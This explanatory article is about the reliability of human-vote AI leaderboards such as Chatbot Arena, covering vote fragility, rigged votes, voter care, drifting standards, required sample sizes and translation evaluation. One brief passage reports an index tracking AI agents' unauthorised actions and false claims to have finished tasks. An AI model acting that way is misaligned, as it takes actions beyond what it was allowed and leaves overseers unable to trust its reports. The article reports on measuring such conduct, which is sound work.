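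In the two votes, one of the previews lost to Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 43rd and 45th. A vote pulls on the ratings in proportion to how unexpected the result is. If the formula gives a strong model a 95% chance of winning and it loses, the pull is 0.95, compared with 0.50 for a loss in an even contest. A few eccentric or careless votes for very weak models can therefore affect the ratings more than many ordinary votes between equals.

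| Data | Deletions that change first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, text | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena, questions about images | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena, websites | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench, expert judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

This result is less damaging than it sounds because it depends on the worst possible deletions. Removing two votes at random would almost never change anything. The test detects a close race at the top, and basketball is also very sensitive on it, although nobody doubts who won the games. The Arena votes were spread over 64 models, according to *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026), and the set is less than 1% the size of today's total. MT-bench looks more stable partly because it compares only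 six models, though Huang, Shen and colleagues also credit its expert judges and carefully designed questions.

The top two models are best treated as tied. Arena's margins of error should show this, but Huang, Shen and colleagues found arenas where the margins indicated a single leader and deleting a few votes still changed which model ranked first.

Dishonest votes are a separate danger. Other researchers, whom Huang, Shen and colleagues cite, showed that a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million could change the top of the ranking. Since September 2025, Arena has discarded votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. Such filters are imperfect. Chiang and colleagues tested an early one on 25 users who had typed nonsense or repeated themselves and 25 normal users. Its stricter setting caught 13 of the first group and wrongly flagged one of the second.

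### When one score is not enough

Single ratings also mispredict votes between related models, as with the two sizes of Llama 3 above. To measure the error, Bakshi and colleagues multiplied the rating gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by a factor k, which they set at 1 for unrelated models. In the same 1.8 million votes, k was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes in one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. At 1.37, a predicted 70% win rate becomes 76%. The ratings predicted that the preview version of the Chinese model Yi-Large would beat Yi-Large itself 55% of the time, but the preview won 65% of their 229 decisive votes.

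The figure for versions falls to 1.21 when the calculation includes ties. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave similar multipliers, but the margins of error were too wide to draw firm conclusions from that set alone.

Correcting for kinship changed ratings by only 2.2 points on average and 8 at most, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. No model moved more than three places in the ranking. The simple rating is therefore good enough for choosing among different companies' models. A developer who wants to know whether its new version beats the old one should compare the two directly. Bakshi and colleagues calculate that about 260 direct votes would give the win rate to within roughly 3 percentage points, while no number of votes against other models would remove the bias.

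### How careful are the voters?

In a rare check on voters' attention, *RSI Arena* hid test battles, each with one off-topic answer, among the ordinary ones. Voters at an AI conference and online passed 100 of the 102 tests. But the organisers discarded 394 of the 1,685 ordinary votes (23%), leaving 1,291.

The researchers discarded votes cast too quickly for the person to have read both answers, and every vote from browsers where most votes were that fast. They also excluded their own votes and any they considered noisy. They don't report how many votes they removed for each reason, so the 23% removed does not measure carelessness.

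The two results are compatible because a voter can see without reading closely that an answer about football doesn't belong under a question about tax. A voter who skims both answers and picks the better-looking one would pass the attention test, so passing shows that voters looked at the answers but not that they compared them properly. In the second round, voters passed slightly fewer of the attention tests (161 of 167), but the organisers kept 91% of the ordinary votes.

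Skimming would also help explain why length matters so much. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes in the first round. It won 57% when the two answers were nearly the same length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. But careful readers may prefer fuller answers too, and the study doesn't compare fast voters with slow ones.

### Can voters tell which answer is correct?

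Chiang and colleagues compared the crowd's votes with those of people who checked the answers. They gave Berkeley graduate students samples of battles between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models, without telling them which model was which. The students looked up the facts and spent three to five minutes on each battle. The crowd's votes matched theirs 73% to 83% of the time, while two students matched each other in 79% and 90% of cases. Chiang and colleagues took this as evidence that the votes are of decent quality.

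Those figures are less impressive once chance is taken into account. GPT-4 Turbo won most of the battles, so two judges who ignored the answers and simply favoured it at the same rates would agree most of the time. In the battles with Llama 2, the crowd preferred GPT-4 Turbo 81.2% of the time and the first student 89.4%. If every verdict was a win for one side, the agreement expected by chance is

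0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 ≈ 0.746

The crowd and this student agreed on 72.8%, slightly less than would be expected by chance. In the other three comparisons between crowd and student, kappa was roughly 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. Kappa between the two students was about 0.5 in one set of battles and 0.2 in the other, so they weren't consistently reliable either. A single public vote carries little information about which answer a careful checker would choose.

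Averaging helps with much of this, and the crowd identified the stronger model overall but understated its lead. Against Llama 2, the crowd's 81.2% corresponds to a lead of about 250 points, while the students' 86.9% and 89.4% correspond to about 330 and 370. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between crowd and students to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. If most voters miss the same kind of error, more votes will not correct it. People often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, so it is hard for them to notice that a confident answer is false.

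A high rating is therefore good evidence that visitors to this site will prefer a model's answers on the kinds of prompts they write. That may be most of what a company wants to know if it is building a chatbot for similar users. But a high rating is weak evidence of accuracy, honesty or safety, as *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) also argues.

Arena has begun to measure some of these things separately. In October 2026 it introduced an Alignment Index, which uses records of AI agents at work to track unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims to have finished a task. IT之家 reports that several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary index. No OpenAI model was in the top fifteen on the text leaderboard in November.

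## Do judges become harsher as the models improve?

Arena's ratings only compare models with each other, so they could stay the same even if every voter's expectations rose, but the number of "both are bad" votes would increase. Chen and colleagues used these votes to examine the familiar complaint that AI assistants get worse after release. Sometimes they do, because companies can change a model without changing its name. But users who have come to expect more will also find fault with answers that once seemed fine.

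Separating the two explanations requires models that have not changed. LMSYS, the research organisation that ran Arena at the time, published a log of 1.8 million votes. The log includes the time of each vote, an identifier for the voter and some labels for the prompt, but not the text of prompts or answers. Chen and colleagues kept 73 open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) are public and fixed, and 33 dated versions, such as gpt-4-0613, which vendors present as unchanging. They dropped 23 names that could refer to different models at different times. This left 1,260,967 blind votes on 2,231 pairs of frozen models, from May 2023 to August 2024.

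### The same pairs, rejected more often

In the voting model described earlier, a voter rejects both answers when the better one falls below the threshold r. For a fixed pair of models, rejections can become more common because voters raise r, or because they read more closely and so perceive lower quality in the same answers. Chen and colleagues call voters pickier if they do either. Rejections can also increase because the answers get worse, for instance if people ask harder questions. They spend much of the study trying to rule out such other causes.

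They measured the change with a regression:

B = α_p + β·t + γ·x + ε

B is 1 for a "both are bad" vote and 0 for any other vote. α_p is the usual rejection rate for pair p, t is the number of months since 1 May 2023, x is a set of optional details about the prompt, γ is their effects, and ε is the remaining variation. The number of interest is β, the monthly change in the rejection rate for the same pair.

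Giving each pair its own α_p matters because the mix of models on the site kept changing. Suppose the rejection rate rises from 30% in January to 32% in February for a weak pair, and from 10% to 12% for a strong pair. If each pair gets 100 votes in January, the overall rate is 20%. If the weak pair gets 50 votes in February and the strong pair gets 150, the overall rate falls to 17%, although voters became harsher on both pairs. The regression compares each pair only with itself, so it finds the 2-point rise.

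In the real data, β was 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), or about 21 points a year, on an average rejection rate of 17.1%. At that pace, voters would reject every answer from an average pair after about four years, so the rise must eventually slow.

A simpler check, without regression, is to compare the same pairs in two periods. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The rejection rate rose for all fourteen, and their combined rate went from 15.5% to 23.3%. The later votes came 5.3 months after the earlier ones on average, so the combined rate rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month.

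### Voters still picked the same winners

The extra rejections replaced votes for one answer or the other, while ties hardly changed. When voters did choose a winner, they chose the stronger model about as often as before. In 2024 it won 66.5% of decisive votes, with a trend of 0.00 points a month. Over those seven and a half months, its share could have changed by up to 1.9 points either way within the margin of error, while rejections of the same pairs rose by about 14 points.

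This rules out careless voting, because careless voters would have picked the stronger model less often, moving its share towards one half. It also rules out a decline in only the stronger model of each pair, which would have lowered that share too. Voters didn't get better at finding the stronger model, as they might have with closer reading, so a higher threshold seems slightly more likely than closer scrutiny. That is only a hint, because a higher threshold also changes which comparisons still produce a winner. Chen and colleagues accept that the votes can't separate the two explanations.

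Verdicts comparing models were less steady in 2023. In the first months, the stronger model's share fell to 9.4 points below its May level, then recovered to 4–6 points below it from December onwards. Few people voted in those early months, and they compared only a small set of models. Since 92% of the votes date from 2024, the evidence that rankings hold while standards rise covers less than a year.

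### Harder questions, altered models and a redesigned page

Chen and colleagues repeated the calculation on many subsets of the votes and with many adjustments. All 28 versions in their main comparison show a rise, and the rise is statistically significant in 27. The table gives a selection.

| Votes on frozen pairs | Average rejected | Monthly rise in points |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17.1% | 1.71 |
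| Adjusted for the prompt's language, topic and difficulty labels | 17.1% | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts, one question only | 14.7% | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 13.0% | 1.41 |
| Open models | 23.2% | 2.12 |
| Models with steady answer lengths | 11.9% | 1.16 |
| Trend between any two changes to the voting page | 17.1% | 1.03 |
| Without the final week | 16.9% | 1.56 |

Harder prompts could explain why voters appear to become harsher, and this is difficult to rule out because the log doesn't include the text of the prompts. However, LMSYS had an AI model label every prompt for seven features, including complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. The model applied the same written criteria to the whole log, so the labels are comparable between 2023 and 2024. Adjusting for them barely changed the result, and voters also became harsher on easy prompts.

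Two prompts with the same labels can still differ in difficulty. Chen and colleagues calculated how much such unrecorded differences would have to matter to explain the whole rise. Their main answer is 36 times as much as the recorded differences, assuming that a complete description of the prompts would explain only 2.6% of the variation in votes. If it would explain 10%, the multiple falls to 2.7, which is much less reassuring. Voters who have learned what confuses a chatbot might well ask trickier questions that get the same labels.

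A company can also run an unchanged model differently, such as by adding hidden instructions or tightening the limit on answer length. Such changes often affect how much the model writes, which the log records. Only eight of the 40 models that Chen and colleagues checked had steady answer lengths by their strict rule. The rejection rate for pairs of those models rose by fewer percentage points each month, but its average was also lower. The monthly rise was therefore about a tenth of the average, the same as in the full data.

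Arena's programmers changed the voting page 56 times during the study, and a new layout can change how people vote. To exclude sudden jumps on those dates, Chen and colleagues measured only the trend between changes. The trend was 2.61 points a month when they split the data at the eleven largest changes and 1.03 when they split it at all 56. Most of the 56 intervals lasted only a few days, which leaves little time for a trend to appear. Still, the gap between the estimates is a reason to trust the direction of the drift more than its size.

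On 7 August 2024, a week before the log ends, daily traffic rose from about 5,800 votes to 7,500, and rejections of frozen pairs jumped by almost 9 points. A new top-rated model had just arrived, which might explain the jump, but so might an influx of different voters. Excluding this episode, rejections still rose by 1.56 points a month.

### Regular voters and newcomers

Ratings of a product often fall because the raters change. Enthusiasts tend to buy first and to like the product more than later buyers do. If a similar change in voters fully explained harsher judging on Arena, no individual voter would have become harsher.

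Chen and colleagues compared each voter's earlier and later votes. The 24,508 identifiers that appeared over at least a month were 6% of the total but accounted for 29% of the votes. Within the same identifier, after adjusting for which pair was being judged, rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. In 11,642 votes, the same identifier had judged the same pair more than a month apart. For these votes the rise was 2.30 points, with a wider margin of error.

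Newcomers also became harsher over time. Chen and colleagues looked only at the first recorded vote from each identifier and found that each later month of arrival added 1.25 points. A newcomer in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to reject a given pair than a newcomer in May 2023. Newcomers had not voted on the site before, so voting there can't have made them pickier. They must have arrived with higher standards or harder questions.

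Both results rely on identifiers derived from network addresses, which is a weakness because a whole office may share one address and a regular voter whose address changes looks like a newcomer. Regular voters are harsher. In any given month, a vote that followed at least ten earlier ones from the same identifier was 2.56 points more likely to be a rejection. But even if every newcomer in August 2024 had been a regular, a difference of that size would explain less than a quarter of the 11.6 points. For experience to explain all of it, its effect would have to be much larger than these imprecise identifiers suggest.

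### Did better models raise the bar?

The pattern fits adaptation-level theory, a 1960s idea from psychology that people judge a thing against a reference point formed by all the similar things they have experienced. As chatbots improve, the reference point rises, and a chatbot that hasn't changed looks worse.

Between May 2023 and August 2024, the average rating of the models in Arena's battles rose by 245 points, enough for an August model to score about 78% against one from May. Yet voters rejected both answers at nearly the same rate, a pattern Chen and colleagues compare to a treadmill. Across all battles, including those with changing models, the rate was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

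The close match between the first and last months is partly luck. The monthly rate fell as low as 13.8% in between, and more than half of the August votes date from after the sudden jump on the 7th. A rough calculation still shows how much the drift mattered. By August voters were 17.8 points more likely to reject the same frozen pair than in May 2023, but the overall rate had risen by only 1.2 points. Better models must therefore have lowered it by about

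17.8 − 1.2 = 16.6 points

and harsher verdicts hid that improvement.

The log doesn't prove that better AI made the voters harsher. It doesn't record which other systems they had used. The models' average quality also rose almost linearly over time (a correlation of 0.99), so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit just as well. For example, people may have learned to recognise the usual faults of chatbots. The releases of new leading models provide mixed evidence, since rejections fell by 1.3 points when a new GPT-4 Turbo appeared in April 2024 but jumped by 5.0 when GPT-4o appeared a month later.

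Because Arena, not the voter, picks the models for each battle, Chen and colleagues could test more directly whether voters became harsher just after seeing a strong model. Voters were slightly milder than in their own other votes. If contact with better AI raises standards, it probably does so gradually. An experiment could settle this by giving people stronger or weaker AI to work with and then asking them all to rate the same saved answers, but nobody has yet reported one.

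The log ends just before OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, a type that works through a problem at length before answering. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, a talk based on Arena's own data, Gostev (2026) tracked the rejection rate in battles between the top 25 models. The rate fell from roughly 17% to 20% before reasoning models to about 12% after o1 and about 9% by early 2026. It fell sharply for mathematics but only modestly for creative writing, and even less for expert questions on medicine, finance and law.

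Since 2024, the leading models seem to have improved faster than voters' standards have risen. Gostev did not follow frozen pairs, so his figures can't show whether standards kept rising or levelled off. He thinks both prompts and expectations have shifted. If so, the models improved by more than the fall to 9% suggests.

### The same voice, a lower score

Speech synthesis researchers have struggled with shifting standards for years. In their usual listening test, people hear one clip at a time and rate it from 1 to 5, and the average is called the mean opinion score. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) had listeners rate leading systems from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, a speech synthesis contest, alongside four modern ones. The old systems scored a point lower than they had in 2013.

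Cooper and Yamagishi (2021), in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, put 187 voices, including recordings of real people, from more than a decade of contests and one software toolkit into a single test with 304 listeners. As on Arena, the rankings were more stable than the scores. Within each contest, the new ranking closely matched the old one, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.98, but the contest scores typically shifted by a quarter to three quarters of a point.

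The other voices in a test probably cause much of this shift. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) describes a test of 187 voices, followed by four more with only the best 93, 46, 23 and 11. In the full test, no listener gave the lowest mark to any of the top eleven. When new listeners heard only those eleven, they used the lowest mark many times. The score of one system from 2011 fell from about 4.1 to 2.8. Cooper and Yamagishi call this range-equalising bias, the tendency to spread ratings over the whole scale whatever the quality of the clips. The bias wasn't total, since listeners still gave high marks more often than low ones.

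Some of the drop may have other causes. The listeners in the full test were native Japanese speakers, while those in the smaller tests were native English speakers, who may notice more faults in English speech. The 2011 system may also have scored well by chance the first time. But Le Maguer and colleagues' result supports the same conclusion, and *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a summary of their later work by the research centre ADAPT, describes four further experiments in which scores depended on whether better or worse systems were in the test.

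Testing the best voices on their own makes differences between them easier to detect. In the full test, only two of the 55 possible pairs among the top eleven voices differed significantly. When those eleven were tested alone, 25 pairs did. Listeners who no longer have to leave room on the scale for terrible voices can use it to separate good ones. However, scores from different tests are of little use for comparison.

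As a field improves, researchers unintentionally narrow the range of quality in their tests, because they compare each new system with recent rivals. Google's Tacotron 2 scored 4.53 in 2018, when its developers described its quality as close to that of human speech. In other researchers' tests, it scored 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Range-equalising bias would produce such a decline, but the tests also used different listeners, sentences and training data, so the scores don't measure the bias's effect.

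Reference clips of known quality help only partly. Cooper and Yamagishi describe an earlier experiment in which the reference clips stayed the same but scores still moved with the proportion of good clips around them. Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, therefore advise reviewers to reject comparisons between scores from different papers. Anyone who claims that their system outperforms another should include clips from both in the same test. Bailly, André and colleagues (2025), in *Hot topics in speech synthesis evaluation*, note that side-by-side comparison also still finds weaknesses in synthetic speech that listeners rating isolated sentences can't distinguish from human recordings.

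Range-equalising bias is unlikely to explain the whole drift on Arena. Voters there have no five-point scale to spread their ratings across, and they were harsher in 2024 from their first recorded vote, before they could have seen the range of models on the site. In both cases, though, an absolute verdict reflects what else the judge has encountered.

### Criteria that change during the grading

Judges can also change their criteria within a single sitting. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) asked nine people who build software on language models to design automatic checks for a simple task, in which GPT-3.5 picked out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. The participants marked its results with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

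Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of mistake they hadn't thought of, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call such changes criteria drift. They describe a circular problem in which people need criteria to grade outputs but have to grade outputs to discover their criteria.

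Those two graders became more lenient, whereas Arena's voters became harsher, so contact with AI output doesn't always raise standards. A grader who repeatedly sees the same fault may come to accept it as normal. One of the two also twice mentioned giving a bad grade to an output that didn't seem bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. This makes the grades look steady even though the grader's opinion has changed.

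Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would settle with more time, because the participants were adapting them to whatever the model produced. A new model would produce different mistakes and start the process again. With nine volunteers and at most 40 minutes each, the study can't show how common this is. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar changes among both experts and lay users, and raises the question of how far they reflect a real change of standard rather than a reaction to the outputs shown. Some criteria became less prominent once people saw examples, perhaps because the examples narrowed their attention.

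Revising a criterion often improves it, as when teachers rewrite a marking scheme after seeing what students get wrong. But mixing grades given under the old and new versions causes problems. Regrading the earlier work fixes this, and is practical for 100 tweets but not for a million votes.

### Drift or plain inconsistency?

A judge can give the same work two different marks without changing standards. The wine judges who gave identical samples both bronze and gold did so within one flight of glasses. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found an extreme case in PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. A user wrote "Hello", and the chatbot said hello back and offered to help. The same person rated this exchange 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

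Ghafouri and colleagues found that when the same person rated two identical or nearly identical exchanges, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%). In 44 of those 136 pairs the content was exactly the same, and the average gap was 35 points. That average overstates the typical gap between ratings of identical content, because it excludes pairs with gaps under 15 points. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the rater had no real opinion to report, as with a greeting. The median rater gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of their repeated pairs, so the problem isn't confined to a few careless people. The overall rate of 19.9% is lower presumably because some raters with many repeats were very consistent.

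A large panel can tolerate a lot of inconsistency because random errors mostly cancel out in the average. But drift is an error that the raters share, so adding more raters won't remove it.

An organiser can distinguish inconsistent judging from drifting standards by having many people rate the same work twice, some months apart. If the judges are merely inconsistent, about as many will raise their score as lower it. If their standards have drifted, most of the changes will go the same way, as they did for all fourteen long-lived pairs on Arena.

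However, inconsistency doesn't always cancel out. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. A panel that gradually added more of the less consistent raters would seem to grow more tolerant even if nobody's standards had changed. Comparing raters with themselves, as Chen and colleagues did, guards against this.

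### Subtracting the drift

Exam boards have a well-established way of keeping marking consistent. Before marking begins, examiners practise on sample scripts that senior examiners have already marked and agreed on. Many boards then add more of these scripts, unannounced, to each examiner's pile, and retrain or stop anyone whose marks differ too much from the agreed ones. When senior examiners set grade boundaries, they may also look at scripts from earlier years.

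Frozen models can play the part of those scripts. If voters become harsher on frozen pairs in general, that change measures the drift, and an organiser can subtract it from the verdicts on any other model. Suppose that an assistant's rejection rate rises from 16% in January to 22% in June. Its maker would conclude that it had got worse. But suppose that over the same months the rate for frozen pairs that don't include the assistant rises from 18% to 26%, or 8 points. By January's standard, the assistant's rate in June is

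22% − (26% − 18%) = 14%

so it has improved by 2 points.

Chen and colleagues tested a correction for this drift on 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes each. Because these models hadn't changed, a perfect correction would leave no trend. Before correction, rejections rose significantly for 17 of the models, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. For each model, the researchers estimated the drift only from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted that estimate. This reduced the average trend to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall, so the method works better for an average than for any single model.

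This success doesn't prove that the voters caused the drift, because subtraction removes anything that affects all frozen pairs alike, including harder prompts or a new page layout. That is an advantage for a company that wants to know whether its product has deteriorated. The method assumes that the drift is about the same size for every model. This was roughly true on Arena, where the rise was between 1.63 and 1.76 points a month for the weakest, middle and strongest thirds of pairs.

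Frozen models are still given new questions every month. Saved pairs of prompts and answers would be a stricter reference, because only the judges could change. Chen and colleagues also suggest asking every voter separately which answer is better and whether each is acceptable, so that a single vote no longer mixes the two judgments.

An organiser should keep the uncorrected figures too. A customer who needs more from an assistant than they did two years ago has good reason to be dissatisfied, even if the assistant works as it did then. The assistant's maker can use the corrected rate to check whether the product has changed, but the uncorrected rate is still needed to show how many people now find its answers unacceptable.

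## When can a panel no longer tell good from better?

Even a panel with perfectly steady standards can give the same score to two systems that differ in quality, a failure called saturation. It has three causes, and each needs its own remedy.

Suppose 50 people compare two translation programs and split almost evenly. Fifty may be too few to reveal a small difference. The judges may also miss a clear difference because they are in a hurry or don't know both languages well enough. Or the texts may be so easy that both programs translate them well, although one would do much better on a legal contract.

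| Cause of the tie | How to test for it | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Too few votes | Calculate the smallest difference the panel could have detected | More votes |
| Differences the judges miss | Give the same outputs to more skilled judges with more time | Better judges, more time, a better way of asking |
| A task that is too easy | Give the same systems harder tasks | Harder tasks |

Collecting more votes won't help judges who can't see a difference, and it won't create one on a task that every system does well.

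### How many votes a small difference needs

Let voters prefer the better of two systems with probability ½ + δ, where δ is the preference margin. After n decisive votes (votes that pick a winner), the better system's share will be about ½ + δ, give or take a standard error of roughly 1/(2√n). By the usual convention, a result counts as a real difference if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from one half, which happens only 5% of the time when the systems are equal. For a 90% chance of clearing that bar, the true share has to lie a further 1.28 standard errors beyond it:

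δ = (1.96 + 1.28) / (2√n)

Solving for n gives the formula that Lee recommends for planning:

n ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63/δ²

Because the margin is squared, halving it quadruples the number of votes.

| Gap on the Elo scale | Preference margin δ | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 0.140 | 134 |
| 50 points | 0.071 | 515 |
| 10 points | 0.014 | 12,700 |
| 7 points | 0.010 | 25,900 |

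In November 2026, the top two models on Arena's text leaderboard, both versions of Gemini 4, were seven points apart. Besides votes that compare the two directly, Arena can use votes from their matchups with other models, but this indirect evidence is least reliable for closely related models.

The total number of votes needed is higher, because ties don't count as decisive votes. In Lee's Arena data, ties made up 11.4% of the votes for a typical pair but 21.1% for closely matched pairs. At the higher rate, it takes about 16,100 votes to get 12,700 decisive ones.

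The formula also assumes that votes are independent. If they have even a slight correlation ρ, a panel of any size is worth at most 1/ρ independent votes. With ρ = 0.001 that ceiling is 1,000, but a margin of 0.05 needs about 1,050, so no number of voters would be enough. Lee found almost no correlation between votes on the same prompt, but nearly every prompt in his data had only one vote for a given pair of models, so his check could hardly have detected any.

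### How often contests are this close

Lee counted how many comparisons had a margin of 0.10 or less, meaning a 60–40 split or closer. These made up 17.6% of the Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes and 14.2% of comparisons in Pick-a-Pic, a collection of votes on AI-generated images. The share was 41% in BigCodeArena, where voters can run the programs that two models have written. Lee suggests that voters still disagree after running the code because they also care about how readable it is and how well the finished program looks and works.

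These percentages are rough estimates. The Arena figure is six pairs out of 34, so its margin of error runs from about 8% to 34%. The image and code figures include any comparison with at least ten decisive votes, and ten votes are too few to estimate the true margin precisely. If voters prefer one system 70–30, ten of them will still split 6–4 or closer 34% of the time. The image figure also treats each prompt as a separate comparison, while the other two combine all the prompts for a pair of models.

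For today's leading models, though, 17.6% is far too low. Lee's Arena votes date from 2023, when the models on the site varied widely in quality. In November 2026, the models ranked first and fifteenth were 34 points apart, a margin of 0.049. By their ratings, every pair in the top fifteen is closer than 60–40, and separating even the first from the fifteenth would take about 1,100 direct votes.

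### Why moving the votes around rarely helps

Lee proves that when the difference between two models is spread thinly over every kind of question, an organiser who can't collect more votes can't gain much by asking only the kinds that separate the models most clearly.

Each vote adds evidence roughly in proportion to the square of the margin on that kind of question, and the formula above requires a total of about 2.63. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of question and one model has a margin of 0.05 on all of them. A thousand votes then provide 1,000 × 0.05² = 2.5, slightly less than required, however the organiser divides the votes among the ten kinds.

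Suppose the same model has a margin of 0.158 on mathematics and none on anything else. If the organiser spreads the 1,000 votes evenly, only the 100 on mathematics provide evidence, and that evidence also totals 100 × 0.158² = 2.5. Moving all 1,000 votes to mathematics would give 25.

Nobody knows beforehand which kinds of question will show a difference between the systems. Lee's theorem covers the worst case, in which the difference lies in whichever kind has received too few votes for how often people ask it. Only allocating votes in proportion to how often people ask each kind avoids such a shortfall. An organiser who suspects that the difference is concentrated in certain kinds can first collect a few votes on each, then collect the rest where the margin looks largest.

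Lee tried this two-step method on saved votes. On Arena it brought no improvement on average. On MT-Bench, a fixed set of questions with human judges, it raised the average chance of detecting a difference from 6.7% to 8.1%. The method also tests a narrower claim, since a model that wins on mathematics may not be better overall. These results don't contradict the savings that Arena's founders reported from choosing pairs cleverly, because the founders moved votes between pairs of models, not between kinds of question.

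### Do hand-picked questions give larger margins?

Lee argues that a carefully chosen set of questions does what moving votes cannot, and that MT-Bench produces larger margins than Arena. However, the margins he reports are larger for Arena.

| | Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models | 34 | 15 |
| Margin that a tenth of pairs fall below | 0.082 | 0.047 |
| Margin that a quarter of pairs fall below | 0.190 | 0.187 |
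| Median margin | 0.321 | 0.285 |
| Pairs with a margin of 0.10 or less | 17.6% | 20.0% |

With so few pairs the margins of error overlap, so these figures don't show that either source has larger margins.

When Lee drew 50 votes at a time, the typical result was 6.56 standard errors from a tie on MT-Bench and 3.87 on Arena. But he reports 3,000 draws for MT-Bench and 29,200 for Arena. If each pair supplied the same number of draws, the Arena result comes from about 146 pairs instead of 34, and it may be lower only because the extra pairs were more closely matched.

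Lee also found that results varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena as on MT-Bench. But almost every Arena prompt had a single vote, so its win rate was either 0% or 100%, and ordinary disagreement between voters counted as a difference between prompts. On MT-Bench, several people judged each question, so Lee could separate disagreement between judges from differences between questions. Adding the two together gives MT-Bench a variance of about 0.081, against 0.102 for Arena, a ratio of 1.3. Lee's data are therefore weak evidence that hand-picked questions help. Such questions may still help, and Arena says that its expert-level prompts separate models more sharply.

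### Early claims of parity in translation

In March 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Bilingual raters had scored single sentences from the system and from human translators, and the scores did not differ significantly, which was how the researchers had defined parity. By this definition, a smaller panel makes parity easier to reach.

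Later that year Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk gave professional translators the same kind of material, either as single sentences or as whole documents. The translators had no clear preference when they judged the accuracy of single sentences, but they preferred the human version when they judged whole documents. A program can translate every sentence acceptably and still give one person two different names, which a rater who sees one sentence at a time can't notice.

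The test was also easier than it looked, because about half of the Chinese texts had been translated from English, and translated prose tends to be simpler. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which holds the field's main annual contest, now uses only texts originally written in the source language and shows raters each passage in the context of its document, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025).

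### What hurried raters miss

Even with whole documents, a panel can miss differences by working too fast. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) compared the original ratings from WMT's 2024 contest with those of two new panels. The ratings covered 497 English passages, each with seven machine translations and one human translation into Russian. One new panel was made up of native Russian speakers with good English, who used the same rating form as WMT, and the other of 13 professional translators, who used a more detailed form.

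| Raters | Median time per passage | Errors marked per passage | Groups they could separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's original raters | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 2 |
| Native speakers, same form | 2.5 minutes | 3.3 | 6 |
| Professional translators, new form | 6.3 minutes | 4.7 | 7 |

The last column shows how many groups the eight translations fell into when only statistically significant differences counted. WMT's raters put seven of the eight in a single group. The full set of 2024 ratings separated just one more group, so more passages would have helped only a little. The other panels found plenty of differences in the same translations, so the texts weren't too easy.

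The professionals differed from WMT's raters in skill, time and the form they used, so their separate effects can't be measured from this study. The native speakers used WMT's form and still separated six groups, which suggests that the form mattered least. Separating more groups also doesn't prove better judgment. The professionals ranked the human translation first, while the native speakers ranked it third, and the professionals marked only 65% of the errors that the native speakers had found. Most of the researchers work for Yandex, whose own system was one of the eight, though it finished in the middle of both new rankings.

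The professionals also scored accuracy and fluency separately. Averaged across the two, the human translation got 83.94 out of 100 and the best machine translation, from the company Dubformer, got 83.87. But the machine scored higher on accuracy, 83.65 to 80.81, and the human scored higher on fluency, 87.08 to 84.08. The near-tie in the averages hides a difference that would matter to a publisher of novels or a maker of medical devices.

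Crowd workers can have a consistent preference, and collecting more votes would measure it more precisely without correcting it. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) confirms earlier findings that they tend to favour literal machine translations and mark down human ones that depart from a reference version, even though good translators often depart from the obvious wording on purpose.

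### Making the test harder

Kocmi and colleagues subtitled their report on the 2025 contest "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". To make the test harder, they used a model that predicts from the source text alone how badly systems will translate it, and kept the news, speech and social media texts it predicted would be hardest. For English news they collected only opinion pieces, which tend to have a more complex style than event reports. They then had people rate the half of the material on which the systems' translations differed most.

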